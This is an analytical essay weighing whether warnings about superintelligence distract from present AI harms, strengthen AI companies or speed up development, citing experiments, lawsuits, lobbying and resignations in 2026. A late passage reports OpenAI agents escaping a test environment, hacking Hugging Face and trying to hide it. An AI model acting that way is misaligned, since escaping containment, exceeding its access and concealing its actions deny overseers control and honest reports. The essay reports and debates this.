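| Technology executives dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation | Partly. Academics, politicians and campaigners speak up too | Probably not. Executives already had power and resources | It could, but companies do this in other industries too |
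| AI companies steer the debate towards future risks | Little evidence. They also respond to present faults that hurt their brands | Probably not. OpenAI allegedly tried to stop staff from reporting safety risks at all | Somewhat, if companies also played down present harms |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | Mostly not. California passed laws on deepfakes | The evidence points the other way. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | It could in principle |

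On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues argue that the amount of attention is not always fixed, and that worry about extinction may draw attention to other risks. They cite 2023 findings that Google searches on AI ethics had grown or held steady and that organisations in the field were still receiving funding. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, cleaning bias and abuse out of training data might be a priority for someone worried about present harms but useless to someone worried about extinction.

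One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. This is a reason to check the examples, though it doesn't make the analysis wrong. The California example is weaker than it looks because legislators spent time passing the bill on catastrophic risk before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The deepfake laws show that the state could act on both kinds of risk in the same period, but not how much more it would have done about present harms if it hadn't also worked on catastrophic risk. A lack of evidence that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from present harms also doesn't show that it has no such effect.

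The reconstruction also omits research and charitable giving. A scientist who spends a year on superintelligence can't spend that year on software for judges, and a donor can't give the same dollar to both causes. Most of the criticism therefore doesn't apply to Crawford and Calo's version of the charge, which concerns what researchers work on.

### What people think after reading about extinction

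The version of this argument about public opinion is the easiest to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

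Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned the participants in each study to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

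Participants then rated whether AI could cause each of several existential risks, immediate risks and benefits ("capability"), how likely each was within ten years ("likelihood") and how significant it would be if it happened ("impact"). The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. Capability ratings use a five-point scale unless the table gives another, and likelihood and impact ratings use ten-point scales.

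| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | +0.28 (adjusted p < 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01); on a ten-point scale, +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | +0.18 (< 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22); on a ten-point scale, +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

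The figures in brackets are p-values, which measure how likely chance alone is to produce a result at least as large. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the researchers adjusted the p-values upwards.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not make people think AI was less capable of causing immediate harm, and in Study 1 they made people think it was more capable of doing so. In Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it, regardless of which headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

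One result does fit the distraction argument. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This is plausible, since biased hiring software may seem less significant to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the threshold for significance. But Study 3 did not replicate the result. It had more participants, each of whom rated every statement instead of one of each kind, and those who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect probably lies between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 is unlikely among Americans. Study 3 had no British participants, so it could not show whether Britons had produced the fall in Study 2.

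The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about present harms, but much weaker evidence about the effect of months of such headlines. They also did not measure legislative time, research money or news space. These are scarcer than concern, because a participant can rate every harm as very worrying, while a committee with time for ten hearings has to choose its subjects.

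### Which warnings move people to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied what messages about AI would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each question showed four messages, and respondents had to pick the most and the least compelling.

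Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers work for organisations that want more public pressure over AI, and they believe the existential risk is real, so they had little reason to want this result. But it suits the strategy they recommend, which is to campaign on jobs and children instead. The test measured what people found compelling, and no one had to sign or write anything.

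Existential risk ranked last only when people had to compare it with other reasons to act. When pollsters ask about loss of control by itself, around 60 percent of people say they are concerned, about as many as worry about AI's effect on relationships or jobs. Search data are consistent with the low ranking. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letters and summits of 2023, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

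If so few people respond to warnings of extinction, those warnings can hardly have captured public attention. The same evidence counts against Swoboda and colleagues' suggestion that talk of extinction raises concern about everything else. Interest in regulation rose because of a present harm, more than two years after the warnings of 2023. But all of this evidence predates Coxon's post. An insider's resignation may affect people differently from a slogan in a survey, and researchers would have to repeat the test to find out.

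### Laws, regulators and courts

Talk of superintelligence can distract governments even if it doesn't distract the public. James O'Sullivan, who lectures in English and digital humanities at University College Cork, makes this argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, writing that "the political energy clusters around future, speculative systems" in the United States, Britain and the European Union.

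Both sides cite Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Swoboda and colleagues point out that it dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and the loss of jobs. O'Sullivan replies that its most forceful obligations fell on companies building very large models, which had to share technical information with the government. These descriptions can both be accurate, since the order covered many present harms but its strictest requirements applied to future systems. People worried about existential risk probably contributed to that emphasis, as Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* credits them with helping to shape the Biden administration's AI policy. The emphasis counts as a distraction only if the administration would otherwise have imposed stricter rules on present harms such as discrimination, which can't be determined from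 the order's text.

Britain's AI Safety Institute is the clearest case of an institution dropping work on a present harm. The government founded it in 2023 to study dangers such as chemical weapons and the loss of control over a superintelligent AI. It also focused partly on misinformation and bias, the journalist David Meyer (2025) reports. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, the UK government (2025) explained that the institute would work on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had always been security, according to Fortune (2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned'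 as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

The timing of these changes doesn't fit the distraction argument, although the changes themselves look like what it predicts. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) notes that policymakers were moving away from existential risk at the Paris summit that same month. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, justified the changes as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy". Fraud and child abuse are also present harms, so the institute did not simply exchange real dangers for imaginary ones. Critics could still argue that bias was easy to drop because the institute's founders had cared mostly about catastrophe. That may be true, but it would mean that the warnings of 2023 made the changes easier, not that they caused them.

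O'Sullivan concedes that the EU's AI Act attempts to regulate present harms, but objects to its section on the risks of the most general models. A law that covers both is poor evidence that attention to those risks has displaced attention to present harms. Better evidence would be a rule about present harms that legislators dropped to make room for that section.

American prosecutors and regulators still acted on present harms in autumn 2026. On 14 October, five weeks after Coxon's post, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI for presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, in Tech Policy Press, reports that their complaints allege the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The same month, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection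 law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, from CBS News, reports that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy.

These cases refute any claim that warnings of extinction stop the authorities from acting on present harms. They don't show that the warnings helped or that they had no drawbacks. Florida sued OpenAI in June and the Commission began its inquiry in the summer, both before the September wave.

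Congress may be more easily distracted than the courts, because all its business competes for a place on one agenda. In September, according to Axios, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". The Los Angeles Times column describes politicians rushing to propose laws that would rein in AI research. Some of the hours spent on those proposals might otherwise have gone to chatbots' effects on children, or to something unrelated to AI. A count of hearings and bills on each subject, before and after September, would help to show which.

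### Donations and news coverage

The best evidence that the argument moves resources comes from philanthropy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with each dollar or hour. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, by the philosopher Alice Crary (2023), describes how the movement began with poverty in the global South and animals in factory farms. Longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who might live in the far future, grew out of it. 80,000 Hours, an organisation within the movement, gives a similar account in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. It looked beyond global health to factory farming, then to future generations, and then to the existential risks that could prevent those generations from existing.

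This supports Thorstad's claim that the intelligence explosion argument helped to move money away from global health and development. People changed their priorities and gave the argument as their reason, which is better evidence of cause than anything available for legislation. But the money moved away from work on malaria and poverty, which are not harms done by AI. Thorstad's complaint is that the argument harms the world's poorest people, and it can be justified even if nobody working on biased algorithms has lost a grant. To show that talk of superintelligence draws support away from AI's present harms, one would need to find donors who cut their funding for work on those harms in order to pay for work on superintelligence. Total funding also matters, because a cause can receive a smaller share of a growing budget and still get more money. Crary writes that the sums directed by groups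 in the movement grew to over $400 million a year.

News coverage could be a better case for critics, since a front page has room for only a few stories. The Los Angeles Times column claims that almost every news website and cable show ran the extinction story in September 2026. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball says the AI industry itself imposed that story. Neither article counts how many stories about present harms disappeared as a result. Coxon's post also prompted coverage of present harms, since the columns that call the warnings a distraction discuss data centres and lost jobs.

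The quiet period before September allows a rough test. Public talk of an AI apocalypse had faded after 2023, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). If such talk draws attention away from present harms, those harms should have received more attention once it faded. Suicides linked to chatbots did become a major story during those years, but the deaths were newsworthy in themselves. The British institute's decision to drop its work on bias in the same period is evidence against the prediction. Researchers could test it more thoroughly by counting stories on each subject month by month from 2022 to 2026.

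### Does a small chance of catastrophe deserve attention anyway?

Some defenders of the warnings accept that attention is limited and argue that a possible catastrophe deserves a share of it even if it is improbable. In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) says that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

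Price proposes the serious accident rate of commercial airlines, roughly one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. Even someone who gave each of the five premises only a 10 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the risk at 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times the limit. The burden of proof therefore falls on those who want to dismiss the danger, just as it falls on the prosecution in a criminal trial, because a mistake on that side does more harm. Price thinks *Nature*'s editors can't have had the expertise to meet that burden.

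One objection is that anyone could then demand attention by describing a big enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities are far from tiny and that leading scientists take them seriously. This answer depends on the estimates having some basis. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, calls them "prophecies" that rest on untestable assumptions. Yet Vermeer and colleagues acknowledged that extinction "cannot be ruled out", so by Price's principle the risk should not be dismissed.

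Price establishes that the risk deserves some attention, but a risk that deserves attention can still receive too large a share of the money. If people allocate money by multiplying probabilities by deaths, the result depends almost entirely on the probability, which nobody knows. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a chance of 1 in 100,000 amounts to 80,000. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects to this kind of reasoning, in which large hypothetical numbers outweigh immediate harms that are harder to quantify. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the effects of automated systems, takes long-term risks seriously, so its dispute with Price is over how much attention they should get.

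Brookings argued in July 2025 that policymakers and researchers with limited resources should spend most of their effort on risks more urgent than superintelligence. Its argument relied on superintelligence being remote, and it found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. That is no longer true. By August 2026, Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development work under human supervision, by the company's estimate. Critics can no longer assume there is plenty of time, but they can still argue for prioritizing present harms because those harms are certain.

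The choice is also less stark when one measure serves both purposes. Brauner and Chan, who helped with the extinction statement of 2023, argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. Price likewise wants the same institutions to handle both, since rules made now may constrain later choices. Measures such as safety testing or making companies liable for damage serve both purposes, but in the training-data example, money spent for one purpose does nothing for the other.

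### Which versions of the charge survive

The evidence weakens the claim that people who hear about extinction stop caring about present harms. It also weakens the claim that governments can't deal with both, since American authorities opened cases over present harms both before and soon after the September warnings. The claim about philanthropy holds up well, but only for global health.

Nobody has yet properly tested whether the warnings take up legislative time, research careers or news space that would otherwise go to present harms. A trade-off is most likely in these areas because all three are limited. *Nature*'s complaint about who gets invited to summits also remains unresolved, since organizers can leave out experts on biased algorithms even if the public worries about bias as much as ever.

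## Does talk of superintelligence give AI companies more power?

Some critics object to talk of superintelligence because they think it strengthens the companies trying to build it. O'Sullivan argues that executives who warn of extinction cast themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that suits their companies because it calls for huge investment, light regulation and very few decision-makers.

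Talk of superintelligence could give AI companies more power in four ways. Warnings about it might advertise AI's power to investors, make company staff the accepted experts, lead to rules that only large firms can afford to follow, or make the technology seem inevitable. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and critics disagree about some of them. For example, O'Sullivan thinks the companies want hardly any regulation, while others suspect they want a lot.

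### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September after three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that this was not a marketing stunt. Evan Hubinger backed him, writing that the risk from present models was low but that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence under control.

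Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, as Huamani (2026) notes in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. The posts shocked Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, but she told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" ahead of the listings, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argued more firmly that when insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they mean that their own work matters more than anything else and deserves unprecedented investment.

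Coxon was not the first to resign with such a warning. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares the audiences. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million in two days, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg suggests that the public had turned against data centres by then and was ready to listen. People also tend to copy a belief once many others have visibly endorsed it, which can spread a warning whether or not it is true, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he is right.

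On 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a plan to ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying it. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology.

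### Do the warnings sell AI?

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies that sell it. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the term to the writer Cory Doctorow's jokes about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps offering investors. Doctorow means the overblown claim that Meta's technology is extremely good at making people buy things, so a critic who warns that Meta can control minds is repeating the company's sales pitch.

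The same reasoning applies to warnings of extinction. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that if AI could kill everyone, it must be extraordinarily powerful, and investors may want to own some of it. Bender told the BBC that the companies' warnings fit a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", as Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports.

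It is hard to show that warnings of extinction give AI companies any power beyond what they gain from promises about AI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter of *Artificial Power* by Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), describes how AI companies tell investors that AGI is months or weeks away and will transform society. That pitch works without any mention of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of existential risk had increased investment.

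Two essays by chief executives also suggest that the promises matter more. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses the visions of the future in essays by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Altman acknowledges risk in a single sentence. Amodei explains that he had previously focused on risks, partly because companies that talk about AI's benefits can sound like propagandists, and then describes the benefits at length. According to *The Compulsory Imaginary*, this lets him criticise hype and produce it in the same essay.

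Fear of AI could still help a company that markets itself as careful. O'Sullivan calls Anthropic's caution "safety theatre" and points out that the company has raised billions by promising AI that is helpful, honest and harmless. A customer who believes AI is dangerous has a reason to buy it from the most careful supplier, but only if that supplier seems to have the danger under control. Hubinger undermined that impression by admitting, while Anthropic was preparing its listing, that the company had no plan for superintelligence.

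Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press to sound sensible, but express fear in private. A company that used fear to sell its products would sound more afraid in public than in private. This is one former employee's account, though it fits with a post by Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

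Once a company's shares trade publicly, researchers can test the claim by checking whether the share price rises or falls after a prominent warning. They would have to separate the effect of the warning from the effect of any news that prompted it, such as the announcement of a more capable model.

### Who counts as an expert?

The better-supported part of the charge concerns whom policymakers listen to. Less than two weeks after the extinction statement of May 2023, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed steps towards governing AI worldwide. He said that the developers who had designed the technology were sounding the loudest alarm and that the world must take them seriously. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that Guterres presented a disputed forecast as the shared view of the experts.

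Bender sees the same thing in the coverage of Coxon's resignation. In Prospect, Philip Ball quotes her complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She says journalists believe industry insiders whether they promise utopia or predict doom, but ignore critics or put them in the "sceptics box". A presenter on the BBC's Newsnight replied only "Wow. Oh my god" when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable".

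Small errors also give such estimates more authority than they deserve. Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, had offered his figure as a personal view, but the summary at the top of The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) attributed it to the company. Ball complains that nobody seemed curious how Hubinger arrived at the number.

Coxon worked at the two companies for about three years, so he can testify to what people there think and how they make decisions. Marcus distinguishes this from the question of whether AI could exterminate humanity, which depends partly on subjects such as biology and warfare. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adds that most of the insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields they expect it to come from. Outsiders also lack some relevant knowledge, since few of them have seen the unreleased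 models.

AI Now worries that AI experts gain authority over other people's work. For years, nurses have asked for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought facial recognition in classrooms. They know things about wards and schools that AI researchers don't. Yet people who talk about AGI describe a great transformation that will happen to workers, and seldom suggest that workers could help decide how it goes.

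However, people can listen to insiders without leaving the decisions to them. Coxon used his standing to argue that no private company should take this gamble, and he suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable. The Korea Times reports his view that no company can build superhuman AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. His warning may have added to the prestige of AI researchers, but he was arguing for taking power away from their employers.

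### Rules that rivals can't afford

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. The cost of obeying a rule can be enough to cause it, even without bribery. Suppose every AI developer had to pay $5 million a year for safety audits. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05 percent of it on audits, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the rule just because it burdens smaller competitors more.

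The investor Marc Andreessen made this accusation in 2023. Fisher and Severini quote his description of chief executives who would profit from a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. In a post on X in October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture.

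AI ethics scholars also accuse the companies of using fear for their own benefit, but Gebru, Bender and their colleagues want stricter rules, whereas Andreessen and Sacks oppose rules that they think would hold back start-ups. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, worries that governments will give up on the hard work of governing existing technology if they build regulation around "a future fantasy".

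O'Sullivan's version conflicts with Andreessen's more directly, because O'Sullivan holds that the warnings are meant to keep regulation to a minimum, while Andreessen holds that they are meant to obtain burdensome rules. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) agrees with O'Sullivan, arguing that stories about existential risk reinforce calls for unregulated progress. A company could want both outcomes, such as strict licensing for newcomers and no liability for its own mistakes, but critics would have to show this from the laws it supports and opposes.

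The record of lobbying is mixed. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's bill on catastrophic risk in a letter to its sponsor, while Anthropic said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* describes OpenAI as spending millions on lobbying against greater regulation. OpenAI's lobbying is hard to reconcile with the idea that it warns of catastrophe to get strict safety laws. It fits O'Sullivan's theory better, because the company can talk about the danger in general while fighting each specific rule.

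Whether regulation favors large AI companies also depends on how the rules are designed. President Biden's executive order reserved its strictest duties for very large models. A threshold like that exempts small firms and puts the burden on the companies that supposedly benefit from regulation. It could still discourage a growing rival from building a model large enough to cross it, and a company that already employs a large safety team will find the duties easier to meet.

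Export controls are a clearer example of a rule that can help the leading American companies. AI Now argues that fear of what AI could do has contributed to the idea that the United States must keep dangerous tools from China, and that this idea has influenced increasingly aggressive controls. The controls hold back foreign competitors without limiting what American companies may build. Governments also have military and commercial reasons for them, so it is hard to tell how much the warnings about AI mattered.

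The ban that Sanders and Casar propose would prohibit what the leading companies say they are trying to build, so a firm seeking protection from rivals is unlikely to want it. But if companies could keep selling their existing models during the temporary pause, those with the best models would keep their lead, and newcomers would be unable to catch up. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support a deliberate slowing of AI development. Even if they were sincere, lawmakers drafting such a measure would need to consider which companies would be ahead when it began.

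### Is superintelligence inevitable?

If nobody can stop a technology, governments have little to decide except who should build it. O'Sullivan argues that companies make AGI seem unstoppable by repeating that it is five to twenty years away, which is close enough to justify spending now but far enough away to postpone accountability. AI Now describes the accompanying excuse that if one company doesn't build it, another will.

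Anthropic used a version of this reasoning in February 2026. It removed a pledge to halt the development of its models if it failed to control their risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone. The argument may be correct, but it also freed the company from a constraint it had set itself. This is the most concrete example of a company benefiting from the belief that someone will build the technology anyway. (Whether such beliefs make a race between companies more likely is the subject of the next section.)

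Fisher and Severini trace the sense of inevitability to forecasts from long before AI. In the early twentieth century the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production to predict that the pace of progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Kurzweil later applied similar reasoning to computing. Bostrom rejected such extrapolation and relied on surveys of experts instead, but Fisher and Severini doubt that this solved the problem. The more recent survey had a response rate of 31 percent, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had organised, which many may have attended because they already took AGI seriously.

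Sceptics have made poor extrapolations too. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a levelling-off curve to internet adoption and predicted that it would stop at about 72 percent, but adoption in the United States has since passed 90 percent. Fisher and Severini conclude that neither side can settle what will happen in the long run by choosing a curve. They want historians, philosophers and political theorists to join the debate, and they blame universities for having long dismissed such questions.

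These critics mainly worry that belief in AGI can be self-fulfilling. If powerful companies and states all think that somebody will build it, each has a reason to try to be first, and their efforts may produce what they predicted. This is an argument against calling the technology inevitable, but it also implies that superintelligence may be possible, since belief could not bring about something impossible.

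Many of the people who warn about superintelligence deny that it is inevitable. Coxon called for agreements between companies, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to prevent superintelligence, which makes sense only if it can be prevented. The criticism applies better to those who say that the technology is coming and that their own company must therefore build it.

In late November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control over machines a thousand times more capable than themselves. Common Dreams interpreted the post as a response to Alpöge's announcement about the Riemann hypothesis the week before. Wang urged the industry to question the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and to depart from its "default path", but he didn't say what Meta would do differently.

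Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with the post's main point but objected that Wang had not offered to slow down or asked the government to step in. Fithian wrote that Wang had not done so because it would take power away from the industry's leaders. Fithian wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate a deal with China. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that there was no risk of superintelligence and that the danger came from the "technofascists" who control the software. Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more AI scientists would have to warn Congress before it regulated the industry.

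One executive's warning led to demands to restrict that executive's own company. Fithian accepted the danger but still wanted elected governments to set the agenda. O'Sullivan, who calls the danger speculative, makes much the same demand.

### What a company's motives can prove

The charge often combines three claims: that companies benefit from the warnings, that they warn in order to benefit, and that the warnings are false. Evidence that companies benefit is only weak evidence that they warn for that reason. A locksmith earns more when people fear burglars, but may warn about them because several homes on the street have been broken into. Ball accepts this distinction. He thinks Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith, but that alarm can work as salesmanship whatever the speaker intends.

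Profit also can't explain where the idea came from. Companies may have helped to spread it, but Good gave his warning in 1959, more than half a century before anyone founded OpenAI or Anthropic. Profit doesn't explain why some people who repeat the idea have given up their jobs, either. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Coxon gave up his job, though both gained attention.

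Phillips (2026) makes this case to fellow socialists in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, which Jacobin published two days after Seymour's article. Phillips writes that exaggeration is common in the technology industry, but critics still have to look at the evidence, since the lesson of the boy who cried wolf was never that wolves don't exist. Phillips cites people outside the AI companies who have given warnings, including Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has spoken about risks to the banking system. Because Bailey's concern is banking rather than extinction, it supports Phillips's broader claim that advanced AI is dangerous more than it supports Coxon's forecast.

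Phillips's main evidence is an incident from the summer of 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment, coordinated, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* treats this and similar escapes at Anthropic and Meta as grounds for aggressive regulation.

Ball gives a different account of the same incident, based on comments by Melanie Mitchell. OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball objects to reports that the AI had "gone rogue", because they shift responsibility from the company to its software. Talk of uncontrollable machines can therefore also help a company avoid blame. But the two accounts are compatible, because OpenAI could be to blame for poor security and its agents could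 still have behaved in ways that would be far more dangerous in a more capable system.

In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer also criticise the left's habit of dismissing AI as hype and talk of doom as advertising. They consider this response dangerously inadequate when AI tools are contributing to revoked visas and a jobs crisis. If AI were only a scam, workers would have little to fear from it.

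Even if company staff were proven to have a selfish motive for their warnings, the warnings could still be true. If staff would predict catastrophe whether or not they saw any danger, their predictions provide no information. A listener should then ignore them and judge the danger from other evidence about how AI is developing, without assuming it is smaller than that evidence suggests. Staff who sincerely believe their warnings could also be mistaken.

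A lawsuit may produce better evidence about motives. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported that month. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite as evidence the company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Those warnings may have impressed investors earlier. To defend themselves, the companies may have to argue that their leaders exaggerated, that their precautions are good enough, or that the law allows them to build something so dangerous. If a court eventually orders the companies to hand over internal messages, outsiders could compare executives' public statements with what they told each other.

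## Can warnings about superintelligence speed up what they warn of?

Warnings about superintelligence could do harm even if all five premises were true, because they could speed up the development of a dangerous machine. They might attract founders and investors to the effort to build it, or convince companies and governments that they have to finish first. Language models also learn from much of what people publish, so they might pick up hostile behaviour from the warnings.

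### Founders and funders

In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that he thought Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Yudkowsky had spent much of the previous two decades warning that AGI could kill everyone. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the goal seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Other records support much of this account.

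A backer can find forecasts of superintelligence exciting and still disregard the warnings that come with them. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, called AGI "the original and enduring goal" of the company in a post reproduced by SuperX, a site that analyses X accounts. His co-founder Shane Legg had written a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence*. Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, also gave money to Yudkowsky. But in September 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*, Thiel told an audience that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Greta Thunberg or Yudkowsky.

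Warnings about superintelligence were part of the motive for founding OpenAI. In a February 2015 blog post, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, in an email later made public in a lawsuit, he told Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They launched OpenAI that December. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, later gave it $30 million.

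According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them, and then built a competitor. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, whom Yudkowsky's essays had persuaded of the danger, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He had also invested in DeepMind.

Capable language models would probably have arrived without any of this, only later. Much of the groundwork came from people with other motives. Neural networks became popular after 2012, when a University of Toronto team used one to win an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google researchers working on translation published the transformer in 2017. OpenAI contributed by spending heavily on making transformers bigger and, in November 2022, by releasing a chatbot that anyone could use. Google had a comparable chatbot but had not released it to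 the general public. Without OpenAI, another company would very likely have released one within a few years.

The superintelligence argument may have brought today's systems forward by a few years. It also put people who worry about losing control in charge of some of the leading companies, which might otherwise have had no such leaders. Whether that was worth the lost time depends on how differently those companies behave from the ones that would have led instead, and Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to halt development is not encouraging.

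### The prize for coming first

A fast intelligence explosion would turn a small lead into an enormous one. Suppose two projects follow Bostrom's model, in which intelligence has grown a thousandfold shortly before the eighteenth month, and one starts three months after the other. When the leader's intelligence has grown a thousandfold, the follower's has grown only about eightfold, a gap of more than 100 to 1. If intelligence merely doubled every two years, the same head start would put the leader 9 percent ahead.

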